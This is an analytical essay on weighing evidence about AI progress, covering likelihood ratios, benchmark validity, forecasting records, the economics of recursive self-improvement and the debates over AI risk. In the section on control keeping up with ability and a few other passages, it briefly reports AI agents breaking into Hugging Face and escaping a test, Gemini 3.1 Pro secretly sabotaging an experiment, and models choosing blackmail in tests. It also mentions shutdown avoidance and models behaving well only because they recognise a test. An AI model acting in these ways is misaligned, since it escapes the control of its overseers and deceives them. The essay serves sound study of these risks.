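| METR's graph, 2025–2026 | Models completed longer and longer software tasks | Partly: METR publishes its methods and results | The time skilled people took | Growth |
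| Withheld results, 2026 | Models attacked a simulated network and found weaknesses in cryptography | Yes for some results, not for the secret ones | Attacks that experts already knew | The task itself |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games | Partly: ARC Prize ran the test itself | People who finished the games, and earlier models | General ability and growth |
| September warnings, 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No, but METR investigated | None | Danger |

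None of these results directly supports the fourth claim, that superintelligence will arrive by some date. METR's graph comes closest, though no point on it is marked as superintelligence.

### How much one result should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a forecast. It is the probability of the result if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

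Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence will exist within ten years. (The numbers here are invented.) A chatbot then passes a law exam. The reader thinks a pass was 95 percent likely if the forecast is true and 80 percent likely if it is false, because exams reward knowledge that a model can get from text. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2.

A reader can picture the odds as 1,000 possible worlds. The forecast is true in 200 of them, and the chatbot passes in 190 of those. The forecast is false in the other 800, and the chatbot passes in 640 of those. The chatbot therefore passes in 830 worlds, and the forecast is true in 190 of them, so after a pass the reader's estimate should rise by only three points, from 20 percent to 23 percent.

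A result that has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the forecast is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 6, and would raise the same reader's estimate to 60 percent. The table also shows what the reader should believe if the system fails.

| Test | Chance of success if the forecast is true | Chance of success if it is false | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
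|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exam | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| The more telling test | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Failing the exam would have been much stronger evidence than passing it, because when nearly everyone expects a system to succeed, its success gives them little new information.

The ratio is easy to overestimate for a feat that is hard for people. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had thought that winning at chess would require progress towards AGI. Deep Blue's methods did not carry over easily to other problems, so its win mainly showed that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is common, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty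 people have most overestimated. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, because its designers had used more general methods.

Selective reporting can also make a striking result weaker evidence. Suppose a company tries 20 independent tests like the more telling one and announces only a success. If the forecast is false, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If the forecast is true, a success is almost certain. The ratio of these two chances is about 1.1, compared with 6 for a single test, so a reader who knew about the other tests would raise their estimate that the forecast is true only from 20 to 22 percent. This is why the review group in the encryption case wanted AI companies to report the systems that their models had failed to break.

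### Whether a test measures the ability

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers introducing these benchmarks offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

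GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is one benchmark that Bean and colleagues discuss in detail. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some had already seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues also object to treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning. They make a similar point about exams taken without a calculator. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

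The review is limited because it excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and stops in 2024. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never argue that it is, though readers then have less reason to trust it.

A benchmark's name can lead journalists to overstate the result. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" to tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset". Machines could do well on some of these tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. She borrows the term "wishful mnemonic" from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about AI researchers who labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether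 anyone still believed that it understood. Reporters can similarly describe what the model did in a test and leave out the test's name.

Researchers can also compare a benchmark with other benchmarks, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 of them. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should differ more from those of a test of something else, such as factual recall. If every test ranks the models the same way, the models may differ in one general ability, or the better ones may have had more training on everything.

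The claim of general ability would gain support if a model did well on new, private problems unlike its training data, kept its score when someone changed the wording and numbers, and then improved people's work in a controlled trial. Much worse results on any of these tests would count against it. Astra's success on private puzzle games meets part of this standard, but nobody had published a controlled trial of its legal work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan likewise distinguishes models from products, writing that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

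### Forecasts written down in advance

A forecast is much better evidence about growth if someone recorded it before the result. Two forecasts in the earlier cases were too cautious. GPT-4 passed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam much sooner than Bommarito and Katz had predicted, and time horizons grew faster than METR's first trend implied.

Skilled forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast threats to humanity. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark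 results that later occurred.

The superforecasters' wrong predictions about AI benchmarks are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving. They are a weaker reason to distrust the same forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on what capable systems would do and how people would respond. The benchmark results were also not independent, so underestimating how fast AI in general would improve could have spoiled several predictions at once.

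Older forecasts were often wrong in the other direction. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A 2015 Guardian headline predicted that readers would be permanent "backseat drivers" from 2020. Citing only one side's failed forecasts can make either optimists or sceptics look foolish.

The Brier score grades alarmed and dismissive forecasters by the same rule. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and one who gave it 50 percent scores 0.25. Over many questions, a forecaster who is always alarmed will score badly, and so will one who is always dismissive.

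Long-range forecasts can't be scored for decades, and they may not be very stable. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2017. The surveyors asked some of them when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. For researchers asked about every *occupation* instead, the figure was 121 years, even though an occupation is made up of tasks.

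To measure growth, researchers also need tests that models have not yet mastered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models now reach top scores within months on tests whose designers expected them to last for years. In one such test, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Researchers could then no longer use it to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

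The best evidence against continued growth would be scores that level off on several tests while there is still room to improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. But growth that will level off can look exponential for a long time. Suppose one quantity keeps doubling from 1, and another starts the same way but can never exceed 1,000. When the first reaches 64, a standard S-shaped curve puts the second at about 60, and most measurements of AI are too imprecise to detect that difference.

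### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate three possibilities that people often confuse. The first is that AI does AI research as well and as cheaply as people do. The second is that AI progress keeps accelerating even if companies stop adding staff and computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The third is that capabilities grow without limit in a finite time, which they define as an intelligence explosion. The first does not guarantee the second, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

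Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The calculation follows one extra point around a loop:

1. A model that is one point better makes AI researchers more productive by some percentage.
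2. Each additional 1 percent of research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, so that developers get more ability from the same computing power.
3. A 15 percent gain in efficiency adds about one point to the index.

If one point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, it leads to at least one more point, and the acceleration can sustain itself.

The true percentage gain in productivity per point is hard to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. But even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, one extra point leads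 to about 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required the staff to become about nine times as productive.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates, including a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Putting different growth rates into their formula moves the threshold a long way:

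| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 31% |

With the second row's figures, a gain of only 9 percent would be enough. The third row may be closer to recent conditions, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore a reasonable best guess with a very wide margin of error. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

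Some evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI can do more than write code on request. When the company compared Claude models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

Several bottlenecks could undercut the forecast. New ideas may need more computing power to test, better training data may be scarce, and people still have to check the work. The Decoder reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose writing code takes 60 percent of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project would then take 40 + 6 = 46 percent of its original time, making it a little over twice as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project could be at most two and a half times as fast unless the other work also sped up.

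Outsiders cannot measure most of this. Anthropic writes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish figures such as how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could run one by giving some research teams the newer model and others the older one.

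Some forecasts can be checked. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Clark could be right even without faster growth in effective compute, because a system might build its successor no faster than people would have.

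### Whether control keeps up with ability

A self-sustaining acceleration would make AI more dangerous partly because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, people would have less time to put safeguards in place. It would not show that the resulting systems were hostile or impossible to control.

Evidence for that claim has to come from how behaviour changes as models become more capable. The case for danger would be stronger if each new generation misbehaved more often in situations its developers had not trained it for, or escaped restrictions that had held earlier models, and weaker if misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations kept falling and the restrictions held. So far the evidence is mixed. Later Claude models stopped choosing blackmail in a test even though they had not been trained on similar scenarios, but Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in a simulation, and OpenAI's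 agents got out of a real test.

A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests is also ambiguous, because the model may be behaving better or may be better at recognising a test. Incidents in ordinary use help to separate the two explanations, but only if companies report how many tasks their agents attempted. Suppose the rate of serious misbehaviour falls from one task in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while the number of tasks rises from one million to 100 million. A journalist could accurately report either that serious misbehaviour had become ten times less common per task or that the number of incidents had risen from 100 to 1,000.

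### The first-step fallacy

Some critics think many of these measurements assume what they are supposed to show. The "first-step fallacy" is the belief that AI has been moving along a single path towards human-like intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. According to Mitchell, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same assumption in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards something much bigger.

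The objection works well against a story that goes straight from one success to superintelligence. It does not show that AI research is on the wrong path, because some first steps do lead to the goal. To show that, a critic has to identify an obstacle that current methods can't overcome. Mitchell does this by pointing to common sense and the ability to use what one has learned in a new situation.

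Some of her examples have held up better than others. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT was doing it the following year, at least in writing. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is evidence that models can now adapt to some new situations. But she also listed moving through a crowd, and physical tasks have remained much harder for machines than software tasks. Those who think models still lack common sense should name a test of it that today's models fail, and say what they would conclude if a model passed.

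Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent and may have put the argument unkindly. Robots have since played table tennis against people, which refutes the claim as Papert described it but not Dreyfus's wider argument about intelligence.

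### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations adopting them. A law firm may take years to change how it works, even though a model can pass an exam within days of its release. They call superintelligence ["incoherent as usually conceptualized"](*AI as Normal Technology*).

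In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and some users found it disappointing. They thought this was strange and suggested that the newly interested readers might not have understood the thesis. They are right not to treat the disappointment as support. If the important changes depend on slow adoption, one weak model is little evidence for their thesis. By the same reasoning, one strong model can't refute it, so readers need to know what evidence would count against it.

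Rapid replacement of workers across many occupations or a measured self-sustaining acceleration would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Years of rising benchmark scores with only gradual changes at work would support it. They admit that their worldview may look almost tautological, and that people with the opposite worldview feel the same about theirs. A view that seems true by definition yields few predictions until someone attaches dates and quantities to it.

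Slow adoption also offers limited protection against misuse and accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss both risks and recommend making society more resilient to them.

A reply on the website LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, this is no more a reason to reject the essay than a company's interest in publicity is to reject its warnings.

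### Why no alarm may come

In his essay, Yudkowsky instead considers whether people would ever agree that the evidence was strong enough. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he argues that nothing will serve as such an alarm for AGI before AGI exists. He expects there to be warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

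Yudkowsky supports this with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples show that even leading experts can miss what is coming, but Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong. He concedes that others were right when they said powered flight was decades away.

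He predicted that disagreement would continue however impressive AI became, and this has held up well. After Astra's release, people still disagreed about whether AGI was near, distant or already here. He also wrote that any general panic would have nothing to do with real progress and might start with a Hollywood film. That prediction looks weaker, because the alarm of September 2026 started with a resignation but also followed a real break-in by AI agents.

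His most useful contribution is a question he asked a panel of well-known researchers who agreed that AGI was far off. He wanted to know the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other a high score on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

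People who think superintelligence is close can answer the reverse question. They can name the least impressive thing that AI must do within two years if they are right, and say how far they would lower their estimate if AI does not do it. An interviewer could ask both questions in a minute.

### What would change people's minds

FRI ran a similar but much longer exercise in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an "existential catastrophe". Most of the answers would be known by 2030. The term covered human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

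The two groups barely converged. The median worried participant lowered their estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent, while the median sceptic raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and no single result in the seven cases comes close to that.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR would conclude that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own, including avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of participants. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to this question but does not settle it, because breaking into a company is a different skill from avoiding shutdown.

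FRI also gives an example of how an informative question might affect a sceptic. The sceptic starts with a 1 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe and learns whether an event with a 20 percent chance has happened. If it has, the estimate rises to about 3.4 percent, and if not, it falls to about 0.4 percent. The event has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which makes it far stronger evidence than the exam pass in the invented example, but the sceptic still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely.

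Most of the disagreement was about matters that no test before 2030 would settle. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

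FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their estimates do not represent experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the worried participants. But the study shows that thoughtful people can understand each other's arguments and still weigh the same evidence very differently.

A more impressive chatbot does not necessarily make people more afraid. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them explained that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI's risks after the release of GPT-4.
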